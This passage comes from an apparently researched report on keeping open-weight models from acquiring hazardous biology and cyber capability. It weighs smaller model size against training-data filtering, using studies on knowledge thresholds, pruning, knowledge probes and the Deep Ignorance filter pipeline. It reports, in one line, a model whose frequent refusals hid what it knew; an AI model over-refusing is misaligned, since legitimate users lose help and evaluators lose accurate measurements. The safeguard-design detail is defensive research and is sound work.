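Random guessing would score 0.44%, so the model had learned essentially nothing at shares up to 20%. The change was sharper for a model with 410 million parameters trained on 1.28 million biographies, which scored near zero at a share of 30% and 80% at a share of 40%. Models with 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters also showed a threshold, but in much shorter runs with far fewer biographies.

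More training barely helped below the threshold. Gu and colleagues trained the 70-million-parameter model 16 times longer with biographies making up 20% of the training data. The model saw each biography about 3,000 times, but its accuracy was still close to zero. A developer therefore cannot assume that a model has learned a fact just because the fact appears thousands of times in the data.

The explanation that Gu and colleagues offer is a competition for capacity. A model can store only so much, and training favours whatever reduces the total loss most, much as someone filling a knapsack would choose the items with the most value for their weight. Using one more unit of capacity on the biographies reduces the loss by

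*r* × *p*

where *r* is the mixing ratio and *p* is how often each fact comes up within the biographies. Using it on web text instead reduces the loss by

(1 − *r*) × *A* × *α* × *M*^−(*α* + 1)

where *M* is the model's capacity, and *A* and *α* describe how loss on web text falls as models grow. A small model still has a lot to gain from common patterns in web text, so it spends its capacity there. As the model grows, those gains shrink until the biographies become the better use. Every biography is equally valuable, so the model starts learning most of them at about the same size.

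Setting the two expressions equal gives the critical mixing ratio. When *r* is small, it is proportional to

1 / (*p* × *M*^(*α* + 1))

To check this relation, Gu and colleagues made some biographies much more common than others and looked for the frequency at which accuracy fell below 80%. That frequency was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power of 1.15, close to the 1.28 they had predicted from the loss on web text. At the measured rate, a fact must be about 2.2 times as common for a model half the size to learn it, and about 14 times as common for a model a tenth the size.

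Gu and colleagues found a similar pattern in published Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, using Wikipedia page views as a rough measure of how common a fact is, but the fitted relation is too loose for precise forecasts. When they used it to estimate GPT-4o's size, the 95% range ran from 39 billion to 1.3 trillion parameters.

### What a threshold would mean for the choice

If hazardous facts behave like the biographies, a developer could keep a model from learning a fact either by making the model smaller or by making the fact rarer in the training data.

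The effect of modestly cutting the model's size or a fact's frequency in the training data would depend on how far the fact started above the threshold, which is the frequency the model needs to learn it. Suppose a fact appears at three times the threshold. Halving the model's size raises the threshold and leaves the fact at about 1.4 times the new one, while halving the fact's frequency leaves it at 1.5 times the old one, so the model still learns the fact after either cut alone. Making both cuts puts the fact below the threshold. Either cut is enough for a fact that starts at 1.5 times the threshold, but the model still learns a fact that starts at ten times the threshold even after both cuts.

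Applying this to hazardous knowledge is an inference, because Gu and colleagues trained their models on fictional biographies. Their theory also assumes that the two kinds of data share no information, but virology overlaps heavily with the rest of biology. The researchers expect thresholds to be blurrier in real datasets because some facts are harder to learn than others, although the threshold for a single fact could still be sharp.

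Evidence from real facts does suggest a more gradual change. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for academic references on 24 topics and checked whether the papers existed. For 16 of the models, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, they fitted the formula

quality = σ(1.48 × log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 × log₁₀ *S* − 5.19)

where *P* is the number of parameters in billions, *S* is the number of publications on the topic, and σ is the logistic function, as in ADeLe. Llama's 405-billion-parameter model gave fully correct references 72% of the time, against 63% at 70 billion and 30% at 8 billion. The smaller models mostly kept the famous papers. Among the references they got right, the median paper had 2,419 citations for the 8-billion model and 806 for the largest.

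In this formula, halving a model's size has the same effect as cutting the literature on a topic by a factor of about nine. The factor from the biographies was only 2.2, so this formula makes a smaller model look much more effective relative to filtering. Part of the difference may be that new publications usually add new facts instead of repeating old ones, so a ninefold cut in publications reduces how often any one fact appears by less than ninefold. Smith and colleagues also observed finished models without varying the training data. A developer should therefore not use either figure to convert between model size and the amount of training data on virology.

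The biography experiments also suggest that partial filtering can backfire. When biographies made up 20% of the training data, the 410-million-parameter model learned almost none of the 1.28 million biographies. When Gu and colleagues removed 44% of them and repeated the rest to keep the share the same, accuracy rose to almost 40%. They were looking for ways to teach models more, but a developer could do the same by accident. If it removes half of the virology papers and repeats the other half to fill the gap, the model may end up knowing more virology, so the developer should fill the gap with unrelated data instead.

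A model can also learn far more from short summaries than their share of the data suggests. Gu and colleagues rewrote real Wikipedia biographies as terse lists of facts and added them to the originals. When the lists amounted to 10% of the original text, the model learned about four times as many facts, and at 30% it learned about twenty times as many. An audit should therefore look closely at tables, question-and-answer lists and machine-written summaries of scientific papers.

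### When the capability comes from innocuous data

The developer may also audit the training data and find very little text about the dangerous virus. Even then, the model may be able to diagnose the failed experiment by combining ordinary laboratory methods with general reasoning.

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) showed why reasoning is hard to trace to particular documents. It estimated how much each of 5 million training documents influenced the answers of two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, to factual questions and simple mathematics problems. The answer to a factual question appeared among the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% of the time for the larger one. The answers to the mathematics problems almost never appeared there. For these problems,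 the models seemed to draw on many documents that demonstrated the method, including a disproportionate amount of computer code, and the same documents tended to help with different problems of the same type.

If this is also true of laboratory troubleshooting, the developer could remove the virology but not the ability to reason from symptoms to causes. That ability might come from repair manuals, medical case reports and code. Removing all of these would damage the model for almost every purpose. Removing most of them might not work either, because a few examples can be enough to teach a general procedure. Gu and colleagues trained a small model that learned to find the largest of 30 numbers with 60% accuracy from fewer than 3,500 different examples.

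Tracing influence also takes too much computation for routine use. Ruis and colleagues say that ranking all the pretraining data for a single question would take roughly as much computation as pretraining itself, so they used a sample.

A model can sometimes reconstruct the facts too. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances between an unnamed city, labelled "City 50337", and known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. No document identified the city, but the model could often say that it was Paris and answer questions about its country and food, without writing out any reasoning. The researchers offer this as an analogy for a developer who deletes a dangerous fact but leaves hints scattered through descriptions of standard laboratory protocols.

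The analogy is limited because the researchers gave the model about 5,000 examples per city, all on one narrow subject, whereas hints about a dangerous procedure would be mixed in with other material. Performance was also unreliable, and the researchers leave open whether the ability would extend to more complex facts. However, GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, so the problem may grow as models become more capable.

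In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) treat the question of which training data gives rise to a capability as unresolved. Three of their 16 open problems concern training data. These include whether unsafe capabilities can emerge in practice from data that a filter has approved as benign, and whether filtering one subject could have large unintended effects on another. No theory yet predicts which capabilities will come from which data. For managing risk, Casper and colleagues most want experiments on frontier models that show how much innocuous data, and of what quality, is needed for unsafe capabilities to emerge, and how this changes with scale.

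They also say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more thorough filtering. The threshold results suggest that larger models do, since they can learn facts that are rarer in the data.

One reading of existing work is that removing the data for an entire field of science gives more lasting protection than removing a niche topic, which fits the idea that a model can fill a small gap from related material. The protection is less certain for hazardous skills that are closely tied to useful ones, as attacking computer systems is to defending them.

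A user can also make up for an open-weight model's missing knowledge by giving it a search tool. Casper and colleagues suggest that a model without that knowledge might search less well, as non-experts do, but they know of no direct test of this on large models.

### Trial runs with and without the suspect data

The most direct way to find out whether particular data supplies a capability is to train two small models, one with the data and one without. In the second run, the developer replaces the suspect data with the same amount of unrelated text and changes nothing else. The developer then compares the two models' loss on held-out virology papers and on other subjects, along with their scores on tests such as WMDP. If the second model is worse only on virology, the suspect data probably supplied the knowledge. If it does just as well, the knowledge may come from elsewhere.

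Such runs take little compute. Gu and colleagues needed 256 hours on Nvidia A100 chips to train a 410-million-parameter model on 32 billion tokens, compared with the 2.1 million H100 hours that OpenAI reported for gpt-oss-120b. A developer could run several pairs with different random starting points to see how much the results vary by chance.

The main danger is false reassurance. If the small model is below the critical size, it will learn almost nothing from the virology papers and the two runs will look the same, even though the full-sized model might learn most of what is in them. Gu and colleagues warn that small trial models may show little or nothing about how a larger one will respond to a small, specialised source. A clear difference between the two runs is therefore much more informative than no difference.

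A small trial can also mislead because it repeats data less than the full run does. Suppose a source of 120 million tokens makes up 12% of a run of 10 billion tokens, so the model trains on the whole source ten times. In a trial one-sixteenth as long, with the same mixing ratio, the model trains on only about 60% of the source, and only once. *Repetition Mismatch* (Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues, 2026) tested a remedy: shrinking the source by the same factor as the run. In this example, the trial would use 7.5 million tokens of the source, and the model would again train on each of them ten times.

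The goal was to find the mixing ratio that gave the lowest loss on PubMed abstracts or Wikipedia articles. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters, short trials on PubMed missed the best ratio by 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1. Matching the repetition reduced the error to 0.15. For the smallest model, with 30 million parameters, matching increased the error from the shortest trial.

This correction accounts only for the length of the run. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues used the same model size in the trial and the full run, so their method does not help researchers use a small model to predict what a large one will learn.

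A matched trial may also exaggerate how well the model learns individual facts, because it keeps the number of copies while shrinking the corpus. In the Hubble experiments, the same number of copies had a stronger effect in a smaller corpus. An unmatched trial understates this learning, because the model sees each fact too few times. A developer could run both and expect the full run, at the same model size, to fall between them. This follows from the separate results, but nobody appears to have tested it.

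Small experiments can still help predict how larger models will learn. Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, fitted a model of capacity competition to small training runs and predicted good data mixtures at larger, untested scales. They assume that subjects share common basic skills and differ in rare, specialised ones. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) reports that the learning phases seen in controlled experiments reappeared in public models with up to 32 billion parameters.

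These successes are consistent with the warning from Gu and colleagues. Dai and Zheng predict average loss over whole subjects, which can change smoothly even if the model learns each rare fact suddenly. A hazardous task may depend on a handful of those facts. The developer should therefore run the comparison at several sizes and check whether the gap between the two models widens as they grow. If it is still widening at the largest size tested, the results from the smaller models will underestimate how much the full-sized model would learn from the suspect data.

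## Making the model smaller: what is lost and what remains

A smaller model has less room for all kinds of learning, not only virology, but it loses some abilities faster than others. ADeLe's profiles of finished models suggested that knowledge depends on size more than reasoning does, and experiments that vary size directly mostly support this. As models shrink, they tend to lose facts that are rare in the training data first, and they keep the ability to use facts the user supplies for much longer. Whether a model can still carry out long chains of reasoning depends on how the developer makes it smaller.

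### Facts need parameters and code needs data

A developer with a fixed training budget has to divide it between a larger model and more data. The number of arithmetic operations in a training run is roughly

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

so doubling the parameters halves the number of tokens the developer can afford. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, tested whether the best division is the same for different skills. Their smallest budget, 6 × 10^18 operations, would pay for a model with 100 million parameters trained on 10 billion tokens, or one with 200 million trained on 5 billion. The largest of their nine budgets was 500 times that. They trained models with between 40 million and 8 billion parameters and measured the loss on correct answers to knowledge questions and programming tasks. By fitting a curve to the results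 at each budget, they found the size with the lowest loss for each skill.

Roberts and colleagues found that models did best on knowledge questions with more parameters than the best size for general text, and best on programming tasks with fewer parameters and more training data. They first saw this pattern on one group of tests and then confirmed it on a second group that they had set aside.

In this design, a smaller model always trains on more data, much as it would if a developer used the saved compute to train it for longer. The extra data made up for missing parameters better in programming than in knowledge, so a small model with a long training run may write code well but know relatively few facts.

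The data mix explains part of the difference. In the original mix, about 58% of the documents were rich in facts and 20% contained code. Roberts and colleagues varied the factual share from 22% to 85% and the code share from 11% to more than 80%, training 16 models on each new mix. The best model size for either skill rose with that skill's share of the data, which fits the competition for capacity that Gu and colleagues describe. But at equal shares, knowledge still required more parameters than code, and the number required grew faster. The best sizes for the two skills matched only when the mix had about 2.1 times as much code as factual material. The suggested explanation is that facts are harder to compress, because a model has to learn each founding date separately but can reuse the rules of a programming language.

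Roberts and colleagues tested the different mixes only at the smallest budget, because testing them at larger ones would have meant training well over 1,000 models. Knowledge's dependence on parameters was also strongest at the lower budgets, so the effect may be weaker at commercial scale. The experiment used programming to measure reasoning, and the ability to diagnose a failed virus experiment may depend on model size differently.

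### What pruning removes first

An earlier experiment found a similar split by deleting weights from trained models. Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, pruned six models with up to 33 billion parameters. Their main method works layer by layer, deleting a chosen share of the weights and adjusting the rest so that the layer's output changes as little as possible. They did not train the models further.

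The experiments compared the models' recall of facts with in-context learning, which means using information in the prompt. In closed-book tests, the model had to answer from memory, while in open-book tests the prompt included a passage with the answer. In another test, the passage contradicted the real answer, so a model that relied on its memory would fail. The last tests gave the model 32 worked examples made from random numbers and asked it to infer the rule behind them, so remembered facts could not help.

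The table gives the largest share of weights that Jin, Clement and colleagues could remove while keeping average accuracy within 5% of its original value.

| Task | Source of the answer | Weights removed |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions, closed book | Memory | 30% |
| Web questions, closed book | Memory | 40% |
| Trivia questions, open book | Passage or memory | 50% |
| Search questions, open book | Passage or memory | 60% |
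| Search questions with a false passage | Passage only | 70% |
| Simple classification rule | Examples only | 60% |
| Small neural network's rule | Examples only | 60% |
| Decision tree | Examples only | 70% |

The 5% limit is relative, so a model that started at 60% accuracy could fall to 57%. The 30% figure is therefore where the loss of facts becomes noticeable, and the model still answers most of the questions it could before. A developer who wants the model to fail a hazardous task would have to remove much more of the model.

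Jin, Clement and colleagues also compared separately trained models from Meta's OPT family, which all saw the same amount of data. Going from 30 billion to 13 billion parameters reduced closed-book accuracy by more than 5%. When given a passage to read, a model with 6.7 billion parameters stayed within 5% of the largest model's accuracy. This comparison is closer to the usual release decision, because developers normally train smaller models separately instead of pruning larger ones.

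They conjecture that every independent fact needs its own storage, whereas one general procedure for learning from examples can serve many tasks. If so, a small model is weakest when the user asks about the failed virus experiment and supplies nothing else. The user can turn this closed-book question into an open-book one by pasting in the protocol, the measurements and a relevant paper, and a search tool might do the same.

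### Newer models and longer reasoning

Later tests support the split between knowledge and reasoning for distilled models, but not for heavily pruned ones. *When Reasoning Meets Compression* (Zhang, Kwek and colleagues, 2025) tested DeepSeek's R1, several models distilled from it, and pruned versions of those. Three of the tests covered competition mathematics, logic and reasoning about time. A fourth, MuSiQue, required the models to combine several facts from memory.

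| Model | Parameters | Competition mathematics | Average of the three reasoning tests | Questions combining facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 73.3% | 83.1% | 17.0% |
| Distilled Llama | 70 billion | 65.6% | 81.8% | 13.3% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 64.4% | 82.2% | 2.7% |
| Distilled Llama | 8 billion | 42.2% | 65.2% | 0.0% |
| Distilled Llama, half pruned | 70 billion before pruning | 23.3% | 64.2% | 6.7% |

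The distilled Qwen model has about a twentieth of R1's parameters. Its average reasoning score was within a point of R1's, but it answered less than a sixth as many factual questions. As with the ADeLe results, differences in pretraining data may explain part of the gap.

Pruning half the weights of the 70-billion-parameter model halved its factual score but also cut its mathematics score by almost two thirds. Zhang and colleagues considered the pruned models unusable. Performance can collapse suddenly as more weights are removed. With a related pruning method, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 41.1% in mathematics after losing 30% of its weights and 6.7% after losing half.

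von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UniComp*, found that pruning hurt reasoning more than knowledge, which is the reverse of what the 2023 experiment would suggest. After they removed half the weights of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with one common method, it kept about 84% of its original knowledge score and 40% of its reasoning score.

Part of the disagreement comes from the tests. The closed-book tests required unaided recall, while the other knowledge questions were multiple choice, so a model could get some right by guessing. On MMLU, a broad test with four options per question, the pruned model fell from 61.4% to 40.6%. It kept 66% of its original score but only 43% of its original margin over the 25% expected from guessing.

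Guessing cannot explain everything, however. Another version of the same Llama model keeps only half of the layers, and its makers trained it on the original's outputs to repair it. It scored 60.9% on MMLU, almost the same as the original, but its score on school-level math problems fell from 76.8% to 30.0%.

A likely reason, which these papers do not test, is that longer solutions have more steps that can go wrong. Suppose a solution has 100 steps and one wrong step ruins it. If each step is right 99.9% of the time, the whole solution succeeds about 90% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 37% of the time. The in-context tests of 2023 required only short answers, so a small loss of reliability would hardly have shown in the results.

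This damage is not a targeted safeguard. Von Rad and colleagues improved the reasoning of pruned models by up to 50% just by changing the sample text used to decide which weights to remove. *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (2025) reports that pruned models did reasonably well on school-level mathematics, the usual subject of their repair training, but often gave nonsensical answers to other questions. A small amount of training may therefore restore one narrow skill in a model that seems broken.

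Storing the weights less precisely does even less to limit capability. In the UniComp tests on the Llama model, the four-bit versions kept over 99% of the knowledge score and more than 80% of the reasoning score.

### How many facts fit

Unlike these experiments, Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, estimated how much knowledge a developer gives up by choosing one commercial model size over another. Li asked models about facts they could not work out by reasoning, such as the year a particular museum opened. Li published the study in April 2026 and later corrected its scoring and removed ambiguous questions.

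The 1,400 original questions fall into seven tiers of obscurity. Li set the tiers using six models, ordered from one with 0.5 billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question belongs to the third tier, for example, if the third model can answer it and the second cannot. The final score is the average share of correct answers over the seven tiers, using the 1,311 questions that remained after the clean-up.

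Among 93 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, the score rose by 15.9 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size. The fit had an R² of 0.91, meaning that size accounted for 91% of the variation in scores. On this line, halving a model costs

15.9 × log₁₀ 2 = 4.8 percentage points

and going from 116.8 billion to 20.9 billion parameters, the two sizes of gpt-oss, costs about 12 points.

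The loss varies widely between tiers. Cutting model size tenfold lowers the score by about 7 points in the easiest tier, 30 points in the fourth and 2 points in the hardest, where even the large models score poorly. The effect on a hazardous task therefore depends on how obscure the necessary facts are. A smaller model can probably still recall textbook virology, and both the smaller and larger models may lack the most obscure details. Model size matters most for facts between these extremes.

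Citation counts are only a partial measure of obscurity here. Li also asked models about 345 computer scientists and found that citation counts and similar measures explained only about 35% of the variation in how many models recognised them. Many more models recognised researchers associated with a widely used tool. The models also often recognised the name of a famous place or institution but could not give its founding date. Li interprets this to mean that each specific fact has to appear often enough in retrievable form. If virology works the same way, a small model could describe a laboratory technique because many tutorials repeat it, even if few papers describe it, and could recognise a virus by name but lack the details that matter.

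#### Total and active parameters

The study also found that total parameters are a better predictor of a mixture-of-experts model's knowledge than active parameters, those in use at any moment. Across 41 such models, the R² was 0.67 for total parameters and 0.41 for active parameters. Models seem to store facts across all their experts, including those that a given question does not use. A developer who wants to limit knowledge should therefore compare the gpt-oss models by total parameters, which differ far more than their active parameters do.

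Li attributes the link with size to the minimum storage that facts require. Picking the right year out of 500 takes about 9 bits, and earlier research estimates that a model can store 2 to 4 bits per parameter. Reasoning methods have no such minimum, because one method can apply to any number of problems.

However, even at 2 bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters could hold more than 200 million such dates. The facts needed for one hazardous task would take up a tiny fraction of that, so a small model has room for them. Whether it learns them depends on how they compete with the rest of the training data, as in the biography experiments.

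#### Weaknesses of the study

*Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (Sturb and LawrenceC, 2026) found two serious problems in the study's first version. The code raised negative scores to zero, which favoured small models and contradicted the paper's description, and about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems cut the estimated size of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Li replied that coding agents had produced the study in about four days, without outside review, and that the method could not reliably estimate the size of closed models. In the revised version, the estimate for GPT-5.5 ranges from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters.

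The relation between size and score is better supported, because Li knew the true sizes of the open-weight models. But Li dropped questions that a weaker model on the ladder answered and a stronger one missed. Because the ladder mostly runs from small to large, this selection partly builds in the relation between size and score. Leaving individual models out of the fit hardly changed the result, but that check does not correct for the selection. The study also compares finished models, so differences in training data may explain some of the apparent effect of size.

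Refusals also lower the score, as if the model didn't know the answer. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1%, against 72.6% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, largely because it declined to answer far more often. This error is dangerous in a safety decision because it understates what a cautious model knows.

### Facts that only seem to be missing

A model may have stored a fact even if it answers a question about it incorrectly. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) separates facts a model has not stored from facts it has stored but fails to recall. The strongest models it tested had stored more than 95% of the facts in its benchmark, so most of their remaining errors were failures of recall.

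*Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that reasoning before answering let models answer simple factual questions that they effectively couldn't answer otherwise, even though the questions needed no logical steps. The extra text lets a model do more computation, and writing down related facts can lead it to the right one. In Li's study, the average gain across 30 pairs of otherwise matching models was a modest 2.3 points. Reasoning raised the score in 18 of the pairs, and the benefit disappeared in the hardest tier, but one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, gained 17.3 points.

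Testing a small model with its reasoning turned off could therefore make it look safer than it is. A developer should ask for each important fact in several ways, with reasoning on. If the model still fails while a larger model from the same family succeeds, the fact is more likely to be missing from the small model. However, the results for the strongest models do not show how often small models lack a fact and how often they only fail to recall it.

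### Where a small model is good enough

Making a model smaller may do little to limit one hazardous skill, finding flaws in software, because the user can put the relevant code in the prompt. When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described several serious flaws that the model had found, including a 17-year-old one in the FreeBSD operating system. Within days, Fort reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that much cheaper models could recognise some of the same flaws.

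Fort isolated the faulty FreeBSD function, explained where its input came from, and asked eight models to look for vulnerabilities. Each had one attempt and no tools. All eight found the flaw, including gpt-oss-20b, which has 3.6 billion active parameters. The eight also included DeepSeek R1, with 671 billion parameters, and Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, so not all of them were small or open.

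Fort is the founder and chief scientist of AISLE, a company whose product finds and repairs security flaws. According to Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026), that product combines proprietary models with open ones that AISLE has tuned. The company therefore gains if customers accept Fort's conclusion that the system around a model matters more than the model. Fort published the transcripts, so others can check the answers, but AISLE chose the tests.

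The small models did worse on the other tests. Explaining a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system, required careful reasoning about how numbers overflow. Only gpt-oss-120b gave the full explanation. The smaller gpt-oss model missed it, and Qwen3 32B described the code as robust. R1 also missed it, despite having far more parameters than gpt-oss-120b, so size alone does not explain the ranking.

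Fort later gave several of the models the repaired FreeBSD code, three times each. Only gpt-oss-120b correctly classified it as safe every time. gpt-oss-20b, Kimi K2 and R1 reported a flaw in all three runs. This weakens the original result, because a model that reports a flaw in both the broken and the repaired code may not be able to tell them apart.

*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* points out that the models also received detailed context, including which code to examine and hints about what to look for. An attacker starting from scratch must search a codebase that may have hundreds of thousands of files, discard false alarms, and turn a real flaw into a working attack. Fort acknowledges that the results are an upper limit on how well the models would do in a fully autonomous search. None of the models proposed the method Mythos had used to overcome one obstacle to a working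 attack. Several suggested alternatives, which Fort did not test.

#### Tests of longer attacks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models on both short cyber tasks and simulated attacks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which AISI published in July 2026, compares two open-weight models with earlier closed ones. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, released five months earlier.

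AISI also used simulated networks in which a model has to plan and carry out an attack from start to finish. The attack on one network had 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, putting it almost seven months behind. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, although it had matched the stronger Opus 4.5 on the short tasks.

These results fit the view that models can perform similarly on short tasks but differ in their ability to complete a long one. They do not measure the effect of size, since AISI compared open models with closed ones and DeepSeek V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters. AISI cannot tell whether the models stalled because they lacked cyber skill or because they could not sustain a long plan. The simulations had no active defenders, so a model that succeeded in them would not necessarily succeed against a well-protected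 network.

Overall, AISI estimated that open models lagged by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The open models were also cheaper to run. A full attempt at one simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At these prices, an attacker can try a model on many pieces of code without knowing in advance which one is faulty.

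For a developer, the practical difference is between a model that helps with one step and one that completes the whole task. A small model might be unable to attack a network by itself but still help a skilled person with a piece of code. The same could be true of the failed virus experiment, where a person does the laboratory work and reports each result to the model. No comparable experiment appears to have tested this in biology by changing only the model's size.

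### The cost to legitimate users

Reducing a model's size cannot selectively remove hazardous facts. The roughly 12-point gap between the two gpt-oss sizes on Li's line is an average over history, geography, science and culture. A smaller model loses facts about dangerous viruses, but also the same kind of facts that a clinician needs about a rare disease or a historian needs about a minor town. Zhang and colleagues advise against pruning or distillation for tasks that depend on a model's own knowledge.

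The losses extend beyond factual questions. In the UniComp tests, the Llama model with half its weights removed kept 68% of its combined score on multilingual understanding and social bias, and 73% of its score for following instructions. von Rad and colleagues also found that a compressed model can perform well without keeping its safety, fairness and privacy. A developer who prunes a model to make it less dangerous therefore has to repeat the ordinary safety tests.

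How much worse a smaller model looks depends on what the developer measures. Roberts and colleagues found that loss on general web text closely followed loss on knowledge questions, while loss on computer code followed loss on programming tasks. A developer that checks a smaller model mainly on code may conclude that the reduction did little harm and overlook a decline in factual knowledge that matters to some users.

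Some users can recover much of the knowledge a smaller model loses by supplying documents, which is why Jin, Clement and colleagues recommend giving small models access to external facts. This makes a small model a reasonable substitute for legitimate users, particularly in a hospital or company that already has a good collection of documents, but users can also recover hazardous knowledge by supplying hazardous documents.

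Unlike filtering alone, a smaller model costs less to run and fits on cheaper hardware, so some developers would choose one even if the hazard did not exist. Those developers have already accepted the loss of rare facts, so any protection they gain requires no further sacrifice.

### A safe size does not stay safe

Better training lets each new generation of small models do things that once required large ones. The Densing Law, a trend fitted to open models, has capability per parameter doubling about every 3.5 months. Over a year that is a factor of

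2^(12 / 3.5) ≈ 10.8

Suppose a developer finds that its 20-billion-parameter model is too weak for a hazardous task, while a model with 200 billion parameters succeeds. If the trend applied to that task, a new 20-billion-parameter model trained a year later would do about as well as today's 200-billion-parameter model.

The trend applies more to some abilities than to others. Li collected published benchmark scores for open-weight models and estimated how much those scores rose each month among models of the same size.

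| Test | Models | Gain per month at the same size |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 30 | 1.99 points |
| MMLU-Pro, harder academic questions | 25 | 0.82 points |
| MMLU, academic questions | 30 | 0.58 points |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 10 | 0.03 points |
| Li's obscure facts | 93 | 0.09 points |

At that rate, a model of fixed size would gain about 24 points on GPQA Diamond in a year, but less than half a point on SimpleQA. A separate fit to 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026 estimated the gain on Li's questions at 0.13 points a month, with a 95% range from −0.04 to 0.33. If factual knowledge had followed the Densing Law, the gain would have been 1.29 points a month.

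Sturb and LawrenceC tested this result more rigorously than any other in the study. They compared models within the same company and the same family, left out the reasoning versions, and removed the open models that had defined the difficulty tiers. The gain stayed close to zero each time. Knowledge of obscure facts at a given model size seems to have changed little over nearly three years, even as other abilities improved quickly.

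The benchmark comparisons are less certain. Apart from the scores on Li's own questions, they come from the companies that made the models and cover only 10 to 30 models each. A score can't rise by 24 points a year for long, because it can't exceed 100%. Companies may also have trained more directly for the popular tests.

The GPQA result is still a reason for concern about biology. Li treats GPQA as a reasoning test, but Zhou and colleagues found with ADeLe that it mostly requires top-level knowledge. Small models have therefore improved fastest on a test of specialised science, even though their general knowledge of obscure facts has hardly grown. Better reasoning may have helped them make better use of what they knew or rule out wrong answers. Developers may also have trained them on more scientific data, so that they stored more science and less about other subjects.

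A model's total factual knowledge could therefore stay flat while its knowledge of virology changed. A developer could train a new model of the same size on a larger share of biology papers, and it might learn much more of their content without scoring any higher on questions about museums and founding dates. The released model would not change, although users could find better ways to prompt it or connect it to tools. The new model would need its own tests, even with the same number of parameters.

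## Removing training data: method, results and side effects

A smaller model loses rare facts in every subject, while filtering is meant to remove them from only one. Its success depends on how accurately a developer can pick the relevant documents out of hundreds of millions. *Deep Ignorance*, a paper from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, is the fullest public account of the method. The team trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered text, compared their knowledge of hazardous biology, and then tried to restore the missing knowledge.

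### A filtering pipeline, step by step

The team began with WMDP's collection of 24,453 scientific papers related to biological threats, which served as examples of what to remove. The collection also included 66,360 papers on general biology for contrast.

The first filter was a blocklist. A large language model read 15,231 of the threat-related papers and picked out technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary writing. It then checked whether each term pointed to a biological risk on its own. The team dropped terms that were too common in general biology papers, and the final list had 6,178 terms. Any document containing at least two of them was reviewed further. The other 91.58% of documents in the main training stage went straight into the training data. This step is a plain text search, so it takes almost no compute.

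The second filter was a classifier, a small language model that the team fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents. Nearly all the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, and a classifier trained only on those might miss the same information in a lecture or a news story. The team therefore had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles, and added web pages that another model had labelled. The classifier estimated the probability that each chunk of a flagged document was threat-related.

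The team then chose a threshold of 0.0105, so the filter discarded any document with even one chunk whose probability was above 1.05%. This removed 4.96% of the documents from the final stage of training, compared with 2.02% at a threshold of 0.5.

The team trained each model from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens with a larger share of scientific and instructional material. The filtered datasets were smaller, so the team used some of their text twice to reach the same total.

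The study's "strong filter" skipped the classifier and discarded every document the blocklist flagged, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage and 9.36% in the final one. The "weak filter" did the same in the main stage, but in the final stage it kept flagged documents that the classifier cleared.

Running both steps on all the data took 0.83% as much compute as the training run, and about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips. Roughly 70% of that compute went on preparing labels and training the classifier, and a developer would not need to repeat that work for its next model. The percentage should also fall for larger models, because the compute needed for filtering depends on the amount of text, not the size of the model trained on it.

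Commercial developers publish much less about their filters. *Deep Ignorance* found several that mentioned filtering for harmful content, but none that gave precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result. Some have not yet built filters for particular hazards. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, personal data and sexual content, but leaves "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" for the future.

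### What the filtered models no longer knew

The team could not use the standard WMDP biology questions unchanged, because a model can do well on them without knowing any biology. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. For almost a third of the questions, three other language models all picked the correct answer from the options alone. The team removed those questions and kept the remaining 868.

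It also used a "cloze" version of the test, which doesn't present the four options together. Each answer is scored by how likely the model is to produce it as a continuation of the question, and the highest-scoring answer counts as the model's choice. Guessing would score 25% on either version.

| Main stage | Final stage | Hazard questions, multiple choice | Hazard questions, cloze | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
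|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
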